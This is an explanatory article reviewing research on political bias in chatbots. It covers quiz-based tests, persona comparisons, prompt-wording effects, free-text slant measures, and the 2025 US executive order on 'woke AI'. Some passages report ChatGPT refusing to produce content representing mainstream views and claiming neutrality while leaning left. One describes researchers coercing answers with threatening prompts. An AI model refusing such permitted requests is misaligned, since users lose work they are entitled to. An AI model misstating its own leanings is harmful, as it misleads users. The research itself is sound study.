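# Studies of left-leaning bias in chatbots cited by conservatives, including on gender

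## Who measures political bias in chatbots, and what they mean by it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about political topics such as abortion, taxes and immigration. Since December 2022, researchers have tried to measure whether those answers favour one side of politics. Most have reported that the typical chatbot answers somewhat left of centre when users give no hint of their own views. Conservatives in the United States and Britain often cite these studies. A July 2025 executive order on which AI systems the US government may buy also reflects concern about political bias in chatbots.

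David Rozado, a researcher based in New Zealand, ran the best-known early tests. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and on 5 December Rozado reported in his newsletter that he had given it several online political quizzes. *Where Does ChatGPT Fall on the Political Compass?* (Rozado 2022), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, gave the results of four, including the Political Compass Test and a Pew Research Center quiz that sorts people into political types. All four placed ChatGPT on the left. Its answers opposed the death penalty and supported abortion, gay marriage, a minimum wage and higher taxes on the rich. Yet when Rozado asked about its politics directly, it said it was neutral, and he objected to that claim as much as to the answers. He wanted chatbots to be accurate about facts and neutral on most questions of value where lawful opinions differ.

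The first results were not very stable. According to The Decoder's article *ChatGPT has left-wing bias*, Rozado repeated the four tests about two weeks later and found that ChatGPT had moved towards the centre on three of them. He then gave 15 tests to a version from January 2023, got a left-leaning result on 14, and described his December work as preliminary. ChatGPT could also reply differently to the same statement. It answered "Disagree" when Rozado gave it "The freer the market, the freer the people", while a writer for the British online magazine UnHerd received "Strongly disagree" and a justification. When the same writer asked about transgender identity, ChatGPT replied that "trans women are women", but that reply is not one of Rozado's results.

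### The researchers and their publishers

Rozado is an academic. The journal PLOS ONE's press release for his study *Analysis of 24 different modern conversational Large Language Models* (2024) gives his affiliation as Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand. But think tanks have published much of his work on chatbots. The Manhattan Institute in New York published *Danger in the Machine* (2023) and *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), which combines four methods. The Centre for Policy Studies in London published *The Politics of AI* (2024), which focuses on Britain and the European Union.

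Matthew Burtell and Yusuf Mahmood wrote a report for the America First Policy Institute, founded by veterans of the first Trump administration. In its statement, *AI Tools Need Transparency Regarding Bias and Serious Threats*, the institute calls on companies to reveal the design choices behind their products. Burtell told Fox News, in *Researchers discover AI can influence opinions on politics*, that models across the industry tend to lean "center left".

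"Conservative" or "right-leaning" is a fair label for these three publishers. Silvera (2024), in *How does your AI assistant vote?*, calls the Centre for Policy Studies "right-leaning", and *Color Me Shocked* (2025), an article by the conservative group MRC Free Speech America, also places the America First Policy Institute on the right. The label does not necessarily describe the researchers, since publishing with a conservative institute does not show what an author believes. Reason's author page introduces Rozado only as "an academic researcher". The same caution applies to Fabio Motoki of the University of East Anglia, whose work conservatives also cite. Motoki and colleagues (2023) reported a left-wing lean in ChatGPT in an academic journal, *Public Choice*.

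Many others have tested chatbots for political bias. German researchers put 630 political statements to ChatGPT within weeks of its release and described its ideology as pro-environmental and left-libertarian. Stanford researchers found that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in chatbots' answers, as Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues in Denmark asked popular chatbots whom to vote for, and all of them tended to favour certain parties, according to the University of Copenhagen (2026). The Brookings Institution gave political quizzes to seven chatbots for *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, and in 2026 the Washington Post questioned six leading models, a test that The Decoder summarised in *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.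 Companies run tests too. OpenAI's researchers wrote 500 questions on 100 topics for one such test, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*.

This range of testers makes it hard to dismiss the finding as something conservative sponsors paid for. But the testers' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems when they used the same few quizzes, because a fault in one quiz would affect every study that relied on it.

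### How a chatbot comes to have a default answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, or model for short. Developers usually build one in two stages, which Rozado describes in his 2025 report. They first train a base model on an enormous quantity of raw web documents to predict the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one, from the text before it. A base model can continue a newspaper article or an online quarrel, but it tends not to follow instructions, so companies do not normally offer one to the public.

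The developers then turn the base model into a conversational model. Human contractors write examples of good replies, and the developers train the model further on them, a step called fine-tuning. Often, people or another AI system then rate the model's answers, and the developers adjust the model to make well-rated kinds of answer more likely.

A political slant could enter at either stage. In 2022 Rozado thought the web text was the most likely source, because so much of it comes from news organisations, universities and social media companies, where most professionals lean left. He also passed on AI researcher Álvaro Barbero Jiménez's suggestion that the human raters might not have been typical of society and might have let their own leanings affect their ratings. Testing base models is one way to tell these explanations apart, since they should lean about as far as conversational models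 if the web text is the only source. Rozado's 2025 report found a much milder lean in base models, though he warns that their often incoherent answers make any measurement noisy.

Companies can also steer a finished model without retraining it, by placing written instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message. The instructions might be to present several views on a contested question or to keep answers short. A default answer is the model's answer when the user adds no political cue, such as "I'm a conservative" or "argue the case for gun control". It depends on both the training and the system prompt, so researchers who use the interface for software developers may see different default answers from ordinary users of the app.

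Most of the early studies turned such answers into numbers with a political-orientation test, a questionnaire that places the respondent on one or more political scales. Researchers most often use the Political Compass Test, which asks how strongly the respondent agrees or disagrees with each of 62 statements. It converts the replies into an economic score and a social score, each from -10 to 10. Negative scores are on the left of the economic scale and the libertarian side of the social scale. Its makers designed the test for people. Researchers who give it to a chatbot usually impose a forced choice, in which the model must pick one of the listed replies, whereas most real users ask a question and get an open-ended answer.

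### Three meanings of "bias"

Studies of political bias in chatbots define bias in different ways. Most often, they call a model left-biased if its answers score left of a test's centre. Rozado's first tests are the standard example. In one, the Pew quiz placed ChatGPT in a group called "Establishment Liberals". The weakness of this method is that whoever writes the test decides where the centre lies. Rozado acknowledges that political-orientation tests have "their own calibration biases".

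Other researchers measure how far a model's answers are from what people in a particular country think. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing Political Bias and Value Misalignment in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compared ChatGPT's answers with the views of average Americans and found a mismatch, which they call "value misalignment". This method avoids the need for an arbitrary centre, but the result depends on which population the researchers choose. It also rests on the assumption that a chatbot should resemble the majority, which is doubtful on questions of fact.

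Bias can also mean unequal treatment of groups. Researchers measuring this kind of bias set aside the model's opinions and check whether it applies the same standard to different groups, such as women and men or two religions. The cleanest version is a swap test, which changes only one detail between two prompts, such as the gender of the person described. *New Report Finds Bias in ChatGPT* (2023), the Manhattan Institute's press release for Rozado's first report there, gives an early example, in which ChatGPT flagged negative comments about some demographic groups as hateful but not negative comments about others. Much of the research on women, men and transgender people measures this kind of bias. In 2023, Motoki and colleagues distinguished discrimination against people for their characteristics from their own concern, which was whether the text a chatbot writes is politically neutral.

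A model can be biased in one of these senses but not in another. It could score zero on both axes of the Political Compass Test and still treat insults to one group more harshly than insults to another. A model whose answers matched the average Dane's might well score as left-leaning on an American quiz. So a left-leaning score is no evidence of unequal treatment, nor does a failed swap test show that a model favours one party's policies.

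### The 2025 executive order

These distinctions began to matter in practice on 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order applies to models that federal agencies buy, and states that the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market. Agencies may buy only models developed in accordance with two "Unbiased AI Principles". "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan and not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can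 readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor failed to comply and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor pays the cost of removing the system.

The order mentions gender only in its opening section, which gives the reasons for the order. There, DEI includes the suppression or distortion of facts about race or sex, the manipulation of "racial or sexual representation", discrimination on the basis of race or sex, and the use of concepts such as "transgenderism" and unconscious bias. Two of the section's three examples concern sex or gender. In one, an AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures. In the other, a model's answer was that a user should not "misgender" someone even if that were necessary to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order doesn't identify the models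 or cite any study. Its binding principles don't prescribe any particular answer about sex or gender, so an agency has to work out for itself what neutrality on the subject would mean.

A score left of centre describes a model's output, while the order bans developers from intentionally encoding ideological judgments. If the slant comes mostly from web text, as Rozado thought most likely in 2022, a model could lean left on every test without any developer having broken that rule.

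Civil-liberties groups objected quickly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, accepts that under the First Amendment the government may choose to buy only services that reflect its own viewpoint. But it argues that the government may not use this buying power to influence what everyone else can get. The EFF expects companies to change their models to win lucrative federal contracts, and those changes to reach ordinary users. The argument depends on that last step, because a company could in principle give federal customers a separate system prompt and leave its public chatbot alone. The order also directs that vendors be able to meet the neutrality principle's demand for openness about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. That is a milder requirement than the one the EFF describes, in which firms have to prove their models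 are free of bias.

The EFF also argues that the order will make models less accurate, because developers will undo their work against racial and gender bias. It points out that men made up over 90 percent of the judges in a set of AI-generated images, although 34 percent of real judges are women. Correcting that skew would make the images more accurate, but correcting for diversity in a picture of the Founding Fathers makes it less accurate, and the order's drafters had that case in mind. Both examples are real, but neither shows that such corrections help or harm accuracy in general.

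The Office of Management and Budget issued instructions to agencies on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires contract terms on the two principles in every new purchase of a model, and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. Vendors must provide basic documents and give users a way to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies may also ask for system prompts and the results of a vendor's own bias tests, such as tests with paired prompts on political topics. The memo sets no pass mark and does not mention gender. It omits the order's words "such as DEI" when restating the neutrality principle. It expires after two years unless the budget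 office extends it. In Lawfare, Merve Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

In late 2026 the order remains in force, but agencies are putting it into contracts in different ways. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the government, spent the year drafting a standard clause. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to the draft, and the "unbiased AI principles" were among the points in dispute (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version mostly drops that phrase, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately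 and objectively. The government keeps the right to test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend them at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October, and according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, formal rulemaking will follow.

The Pentagon has stayed closer to the original wording. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo that says compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and provides template language for enforcing the Unbiased AI Principles. Buyers may adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase.

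## Giving chatbots political questionnaires

Much of the evidence from 2023 and 2024 that conservatives cite comes from giving chatbots quizzes written for people. The models in those studies are several generations old, so the results don't describe today's chatbots. The studies still matter because later researchers copied their methods and people still quote their numbers.

### Rozado's tests

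For the 15 tests in his 2023 Manhattan Institute report, Rozado typed each question into ChatGPT and entered its replies in the online forms. Every test put ChatGPT on the left except the Nolan Test, which scores economic and personal issues separately and rated it a moderate. Some replies were well to the left. For instance, ChatGPT agreed that people who refuse to work should still get unemployment benefits. Repeating the tests gave similar results. Rozado also published a paper on the subject that year, *The Political Biases of ChatGPT*, in an academic journal.

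He then tried to produce the opposite lean by fine-tuning a close relative of ChatGPT's model on 354 right-leaning answers to test questions and 224 longer answers, partly inspired by conservative writers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton. Another model reworded the questions to enlarge the set. The computing cost less than $300. The new model, which he called RightWingGPT, consistently gave right-of-centre answers on tests he had kept out of the training. This shows that a fairly small set of examples can change a model's politics, and that the technology does not make a left lean unavoidable. It does not show how ChatGPT got its own lean, which could have been deliberate or accidental.

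Rozado repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (PLOS ONE, 2024). In December 2023 and January 2024, he gave 11 tests, ten times each, to 24 conversational models, including GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and Grok.

A script put each question to the model in a fresh chat, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. The prompt had four parts: an opening phrase, the question or statement, the permitted answers, and a closing phrase telling the model to choose one. The script picked the opening and closing phrases at random from sets of 18 and 28 neutral wordings. Because models often reply with a paragraph instead of naming an option, another model, GPT-3.5, matched each reply to a permitted answer. Rozado checked 119 of these matches and agreed with 93 percent of them. If a reply matched no option, the script asked again, up to ten times. After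 that it left the question blank, or entered a random answer on the three tests that do not accept blanks. It entered a random answer for only 105 of 96,240 questions.

On average 11 percent of replies were invalid, but for GPT-4 the figure was 33 percent, mostly because it said that it had no political preferences. The script discarded these refusals and asked again, so GPT-4's score reflects only the answers in which it picked a side, and its refusals did not move the score towards the centre.

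On the Political Compass Test, the 24 models averaged -3.69 on the economic scale and -4.19 on the social scale, which is left-wing and libertarian. Most of the other tests also put them on the left. On the American version of iSideWith, a quiz that matches people to parties, the models' answers were closer to the positions of the Democrats and Greens than to those of the Republicans and Libertarians. On the British version they were closer to Labour, the Liberal Democrats and Sinn Féin than to the Conservatives and the Democratic Unionists. The Nolan Test was again the exception, classing most of the models as centrist. Rozado could not explain this and called for more research into whether such tests are valid and reliable. The discrepancy suggests that results depend partly on the choice of quiz.

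He also reported an effect size, Cohen's d, which is easy to misread. It is the distance of the average score from zero, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread:

d = -3.69 / 1.74 ≈ -2.1

The effect size of -2.1 shows that the models lean consistently in the same direction, but it doesn't measure how far they lean. By the usual rule of thumb an effect beyond 0.8 in either direction is large, but this one is based on the spread of 1.74 among the 24 models, not the spread among voters. If every model had scored between -0.6 and -0.4, the effect size would have been at least twice as large, although the models would hardly have leaned at all. How far left they are depends on the mean score of -3.69, a little over a third of the way from the centre to the left end of the scale, and on where the test's makers put the centre. The 24 models also may not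 be fully independent. Rozado suggests that some developers may have trained their models on text written by ChatGPT and so passed on its lean, though he doubts that this accounts for every model.

The study does not establish what causes the lean. Rozado gave the same tests to five base models, and they scored close to the centre. This could mean that the lean comes from fine-tuning, but random answers would have produced much the same scores. About 42 percent of the base models' replies were invalid, and Rozado agreed with GPT-3.5's interpretation of the replies only 56 percent of the time. He calls these results inconclusive. He also warns against taking the study as evidence that companies deliberately put political preferences into their models. The lean could be an unintended result of the instructions companies give to the people who label training data, or of prevailing cultural norms.

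In March 2026 a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative group, credited the PLOS ONE study with finding that 23 of 24 models lean left, but the study contains no such count. The figure appears to come from Rozado's report for the Centre for Policy Studies, which assessed text that models wrote freely instead of their quiz answers. Both publications found a left lean, but the error makes a think tank's figure seem to come from a peer-reviewed journal.

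### Comparing a model with its own idea of a partisan

Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, avoided relying on where a test places the political centre. They asked a model to answer the 62 Political Compass statements both by default and as an average Democrat or Republican. They reasoned that if the model had no lean, its default answers should match neither the Democrat's nor the Republican's.

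To allow for random variation in the answers, the researchers repeated the whole exercise 100 times, shuffling the statements each time. They scored the answers from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 3 for "strongly agree" and averaged them for each statement. Then they calculated the correlation between the default averages and each partisan's across the 62 statements. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly, and -1 means they move in exactly opposite directions.

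The default answers had a correlation of 0.96 with the average Democrat's and -0.12 with the average Republican's, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correlation with a "radical Republican's" answers was -0.86. The researchers also had the model imitate partisans in two other countries. Its default answers had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a supporter of Lula, Brazil's left-wing president, and 0.98 with those of a Labour supporter in Britain.

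Motoki and his co-authors made two further checks. The first was a placebo test with 62 questions unrelated to politics, such as whether people would rather buy a house than rent a flat. The model's default answers closely followed those it gave when playing a Democrat and a Republican, as they should if the party labels alone were not producing the result. In the second, the model played members of different professions. Its economist, journalist, professor and government employee all answered much like its Democrat, and surveys find that people in these jobs lean towards the Democrats or at least away from the Republicans. But its soldier was also closer to the Democrat, although American soldiers and veterans lean Republican.

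Motoki and colleagues count the soldier as further evidence of bias. It could equally mean that the model was poor at imitating people, which would be a problem for a method that relies on imitation. On the Political Compass statement that economic globalisation should primarily serve humanity rather than the interests of multinational corporations, the model's average Republican agreed more strongly than its average Democrat, by 2.41 to 2.01, while its radical Republican scored only 0.81. Stuart Armstrong of the company Aligned AI argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study measuring political bias in ChatGPT* that if ChatGPT is bad at playing a persona, this method will make its ordinary answers look biased even when they are not. He added that many politicised questions have correct answers, so agreement with one side might reflect accuracy.

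### Which model did they test?

The University of East Anglia announced that the study by Motoki and his co-authors had found a "significant and systemic left-wing bias" in ChatGPT. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor correctly replied, in AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, that the researchers had not tested ChatGPT. Birchtree's *Figuring out how to report on the fundamental chaos of LLMs* points out that the study's supplementary document identifies the model as text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The researchers had chosen it because OpenAI described ChatGPT as based on the GPT-3.5 series, which includes text-davinci-003.

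Narayanan and Kapoor then put the 62 statements to ChatGPT themselves, without making it choose an option. The GPT-4 version declined to give an opinion on 52 (84 percent) and answered five directly. The free version, running on GPT-3.5, declined 33 times and answered 24 directly. When they required a multiple-choice answer, both versions gave one about 80 percent of the time. They object that forced answers reveal little about how a chatbot might influence users in ordinary conversation.

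A more damaging problem is the order in which the prompt named the parties. For each statement, it asked the model to give its own choice, then the average Democrat's, then the average Republican's. Colin Fraser, whose findings Narayanan and Kapoor added to their post, tried the prompt on ChatGPT with the parties reversed, and its own answers then matched the average Republican's most of the time. Birchtree quotes his finding that, 81 percent of the time, ChatGPT agreed with whichever party the prompt named first, possibly because the answer the model has just written for itself influences the one next to it.

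Fraser tested a different model, so his test does not prove that the order caused the original result. But Motoki and his co-authors shuffled only the statements and always put the Democrat first, so their 100 repetitions could not have revealed an effect of the order. The correlation of 0.96 is therefore weak evidence. Their simpler result is stronger evidence because it does not depend on the partisans' answers. When they scored the default answers with the Political Compass formula, most fell on the left.

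Motoki and colleagues have answered only some of these criticisms. According to VOI's *Academics Dispute Opinions Regarding Research Papers That Claim ChatGPT Has Left Political*, they said that the study was not the last word, and co-author Victor Rangel acknowledged criticisms of the questions and of the randomness of the output. Their 2025 paper identifies the earlier model only as "GPT-3.5". But it fixes a weakness of the first design by using real people from a Pew survey instead of partisans impersonated by ChatGPT. The researchers asked GPT-4 to answer as an average American and measured how closely its answers followed those of left-wing respondents. The slope was 0.75, compared with 0.45 for the actual average American. This is better evidence of a lean, but it measures how GPT-4 portrays Americans, not how it answers by default.

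### Changing the question

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues tested the forced choice more systematically in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). They found 12 earlier studies that gave models the Political Compass Test, ten of which pushed the model to pick one of the four options. The test has no neutral option, so a model that takes no side cannot give a valid answer.

They first gave ten models the statements and the options without requiring them to choose one. Three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and the model that gave the most, a version of Mistral, did so for only about three-quarters of the statements. The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies. In 63 the model gave arguments for both sides, and in only six did it refuse to respond. Next they tried increasingly forceful instructions, ending with the threat that the user would lose their job and their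 grandmother would die. The GPT-3.5 models then mostly chose an option, but GPT-4 still produced almost no valid answers. Yet Rozado got valid replies from GPT-4 about two-thirds of the time, and Narayanan and Kapoor about 80 percent of the time. All three teams were working within about six months of each other, so how often a model takes sides evidently depends a great deal on its version and on how the researcher asks.

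The wording also changed the scores. Röttger and colleagues tried ten equivalent versions of the opening question on the two most compliant models. When they asked GPT-3.5 how it "perceives" each statement, it scored -1.5 on the economic scale and -1.9 on the social scale. When they asked it to "state your opinion", it scored -3.2 and -4.4. That gap is bigger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Political Compass website's 2020 chart. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements, depending on the wording. Yet both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart throughout.

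Finally, the researchers asked the same two models to argue a position in their own words, for example in a blog post. On about a third of the statements, the models mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed when writing freely, and the reverse never happened. About two-thirds of the changes that affected the economic score moved it to the right. This suggests that the quiz format exaggerated the economic lean of these two models. But this prompt also told the models to take a clear stance, so the test still didn't closely resemble ordinary use.

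Rozado replied to an early version of this study in a paper of his own. He accepts that the forced choice is a valid concern, but rejects the comparison with a spinning arrow because the models he tested gave consistent results. A model's score on a given test typically varied by only about 8 percent of its average over ten attempts, even though the wording around the questions changed at random. When he repeated the experiment without the closing phrase that told the model to choose, more replies were invalid, but the conversational models' scores barely changed.

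The two findings are compatible. Rozado's script chose a new wording for every question, so the effects of different wordings would tend to cancel out over a whole test. Röttger and colleagues kept one wording for all 62 statements, so its full effect showed in the results. Rozado's stable averages are good evidence about the direction of the lean, but a single score from a single prompt, which many smaller tests report, could easily be off by a couple of points.

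Another approach is to count only answers that stay consistent when the question is reworded. For *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (2024), Ceron, Falk and colleagues took 239 policy statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. They rephrased the statements, negated them, reversed their meaning, swapped the order of the answer options, and collected 30 replies to each prompt. They counted a model's view on a statement only if it passed every test. For example, a model that supported a policy also had to oppose the negated version. Models were much worse than people at handling negation, and the base models gave no reliable answers.

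The larger models passed more of these tests, and the reliable answers matched left-wing parties more often than centrist or right-wing ones. Ceron and colleagues think one can safely claim a left lean only for models with at least 20 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The lean also varied by subject, which an overall score of "left" does not show. The larger models' answers reliably supported environmental protection, a bigger welfare state and a liberal society, but they also supported law-and-order policies, which are usually associated with the right. On migration, one of the most divisive issues in European politics, their answers showed no consistent position.

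### Later tests

In autumn 2025, researchers at Brookings gave the Political Compass Test and the Pew quiz to seven chatbots, using the wording of a 2024 prompt by Rozado. They asked each question three times, in new chats, and recorded the most common answer. If a chatbot declined, they repeated the instruction to choose an answer, up to five times. Most answered after one or two reminders, and the mainstream chatbots that answered were still mostly on the left.

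Gemini refused every time, and replied that as an AI it had no political beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 usually answered, with added context, but its successor, Sonnet 4.5, refused much more often and sometimes stated that it was choosing an option arbitrarily because the user insisted. The questionnaire doesn't work for models like Gemini and Sonnet 4.5. Rozado's method of repeating a question until the model answers would still produce a score, but only from the few occasions when it answered.

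Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass Test since earlier testing. Its owner, Elon Musk, had publicly promised to fix an answer he disliked, and Brookings thinks fine-tuning is the most likely cause of the shift. But the Pew quiz still classed Grok as an "Establishment Liberal", the same group as ChatGPT in 2022. Two of the seven chatbots came from conservative social media companies. Gab's Arya came out as the most conservative of the seven, although it changed its answer between attempts on 42.5 percent of the questions. Truth Social's Truth Search cited mostly conservative sources but scored on the left in both quizzes.

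The 2026 University of Copenhagen study asked chatbots whom to vote for instead of giving them such quizzes. A voter might ask a chatbot that question, but probably wouldn't ask about most of the statements in the Political Compass Test.

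## Measuring political slant in what chatbots write freely

Rozado conceded in *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective* that picking answers from a fixed list might not reflect how people typically use chatbots. Studying open-ended answers avoids that problem, but researchers then have to decide which way each answer leans. They have tried counting words, asking other models and asking thousands of Americans. They mostly agree that the answers lean left but disagree on which companies' models lean furthest.

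### Rozado's four measures

For his January 2025 Manhattan Institute report, Rozado tested 20 conversational models, six base models and two deliberately slanted ones, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT. He had each model write 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics, and 15 short pieces about each of 290 politicians, judges and journalists. He measured slant by the models' vocabulary, the viewpoint of their policy advice, their sentiment towards the public figures and their scores on three political-orientation tests.

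The vocabulary measure adapts a method that the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro applied to American newspapers in 2010. Rozado searched speeches in Congress from 2010 to 2022 for word pairs that one party used much more than the other. He dropped pairs that rarely appear in the New York Times and kept the 1,000 most partisan for each side. The Democrats' list includes "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and the Republicans' includes "southern border" and "job creators".

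To compare a model's vocabulary with each party's, he used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of proportions are. With base-2 logarithms it runs from 0, when the proportions are identical, to 1, when the two sides have no terms in common. If p and q are the two sides' proportions for a term and m is the average of p and q, then

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

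where Σ means adding up over all the terms.

Suppose there were only two terms, "gun violence" and "southern border". Democrats use them in the proportions 80/20, Republicans 20/80 and a model 60/40. The average of the model's and the Democrats' proportions is 70/30, so the divergence between them is

½ [0.6 log₂(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.3)] + ½ [0.8 log₂(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.3)] ≈ 0.035

The same calculation for the model and the Republicans gives about 0.125. Rozado subtracts the Republican figure from the Democratic one, giving 0.035 - 0.125 = -0.09. The negative result means the text is closer to the Democrats. The model would score zero if it used the two terms equally often.

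All the conversational models scored closer to the Democrats. To check the method, Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets and compared the results with bias ratings from the company AllSides. The correlation was 0.80, so the measure ranks news outlets well from left to right. But a correlation can't show where the centre is, because adding the same amount to every outlet's score wouldn't change the correlation.

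RightwingGPT scored only slightly on the Republican side, and Rozado suggests that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget". If so, a neutral text would score as somewhat Democratic. The choice of topics may also have affected the scores. "Voting rights" is both one of the Democratic phrases and one of the topics Rozado set, and an answer on that topic would almost certainly include the phrase. Other topics may have prompted Republican phrases, so the net effect is unclear.

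Rozado had another model, GPT-4o mini, label each policy recommendation left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. By its labels, every conversational model gave mostly left-leaning advice. Rozado does not report checking these labels against human judgement. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that models often labelled neutral news articles left-leaning. If GPT-4o mini shares that tendency, Rozado's result exaggerates the lean. However, GPT-4o mini labelled most of RightwingGPT's advice right-leaning, so it can distinguish the two sides.

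GPT-4o mini also rated the sentiment of each text about a public figure as negative (-1), neutral (0) or positive (+1). The conversational models wrote more favourably about people on the left than on the right. The two groups are hard to compare because their records differ. A text that mentions a politician's criminal conviction will probably get a lower sentiment score, even if the mention is fair.

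On the three questionnaires the conversational models again averaged left of centre. Rozado then combined the four results into one ranking. Since they were on different scales, he first standardised each one:

z = (x - μ) / σ

Here x is a model's result, μ is the average for the group and σ is the standard deviation. He then averaged each model's four z-scores. Using z-scores makes the measures comparable but removes each scale's neutral point. A z-score of zero means a model is average for the group, even if the whole group is far to the left. The ranking therefore shows which models lean further than others, but not how far any is from neutral.

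Google's small Gemma 1.1 2b ranked as the least biased conversational model, followed by xAI's Grok. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash ranked last, just below GPT-4o and a version of Mistral's Mixtral. Rozado warns that a different mix of methods might change the ranking. His four measures also overlap, because the vocabulary and viewpoint measures use the same policy texts and GPT-4o mini supplied the ratings for two of the four. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent measures would be.

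Rozado had already used similar methods in his 2024 report for the Centre for Policy Studies, in which the only model without a left lean was one designed to be right of centre. Attenborough (2024) gives some of the report's figures in *‘Woke’ chatbots discriminate against free speech, according to new study*. More than 80 percent of the models' policy recommendations for the EU and Britain were left of centre. Average sentiment was +0.71 towards the main left-leaning parties in large European countries and +0.15 towards the right-leaning ones. It was close to neutral for "far-left" and "hard-left" positions (+0.06) but strongly negative for their right-wing equivalents (-0.77). On housing, the models emphasised rent controls and rarely mentioned building more homes. This omission is useful evidence because readers can check it themselves without relying on a model's labels.

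Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) compared survey answers and found that GPT-4 portrayed the average American as further left than actual Americans are. They also had ChatGPT produce text and images on political themes, and found political leanings whose size and direction depended on the theme. ChatGPT repeatedly refused to produce content representing some mainstream views, saying the content might be misinformation or biased.

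### Asking Americans to judge

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford measured slant by asking the public to judge it. According to Harrison, they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. The topics included the death penalty, school vouchers, birthright citizenship and transgender rights. They then showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers without naming the models. According to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, respondents judged which answer was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and in which direction. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports a total of 180,126 judgements.

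On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven. This agreement is the study's strongest evidence, because conservative sensitivity alone can't explain it. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. Respondents saw OpenAI's o3 as left-leaning on 27 questions and neutral on three, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as left-leaning on six, neutral on 21 and right-leaning on three.

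The researchers also tried instructing the models to be neutral. The new answers contained more words such as "balance" and "complex", and respondents found them less slanted and better in quality. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models. Hall cautions, however, that what users think is neutral may not always be factually correct.

The results for Google and xAI are nearly the reverse of Rozado's. Respondents placed Google's models closest to neutral and xAI's second furthest to the left, whereas Rozado ranked Grok second least biased and the two Gemini models last. This is probably partly because the models had changed. Rozado tested Gemini 1.5 and a beta version of Grok, while the later study included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models from the same company can also differ a great deal. Rozado ranked Gemma, another Google model, least biased.

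The two methods also measure different things. Rozado's ranking reflects vocabulary, sentiment towards politicians and quiz answers, while Westwood and his colleagues asked readers whether an answer on policy seemed to take a side. A model that set out both sides of the gun debate in phrases more typical of Democrats could seem balanced to readers but left-leaning by Rozado's measure of vocabulary.

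Grok's results suggest that measured slant depends on the method. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that respondents placed Grok furthest left in a later round of the survey, which covered models released by late summer 2025. That autumn, Brookings found that Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass Test. Researchers would have to test the same versions with both methods to separate the effects of method and version.

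### The Washington Post test and a replication

In June 2026 the Washington Post put the questions from Westwood and his colleagues to six newer models. A reporter read each answer and recorded whether it contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers. The Decoder lists the figures for the others as 70 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50 for Gab's Arya, 43 for Claude Opus 4.8, 40 for Grok 4.3 and 7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Post asked every question five times to check consistency, and the shares stayed fairly stable.

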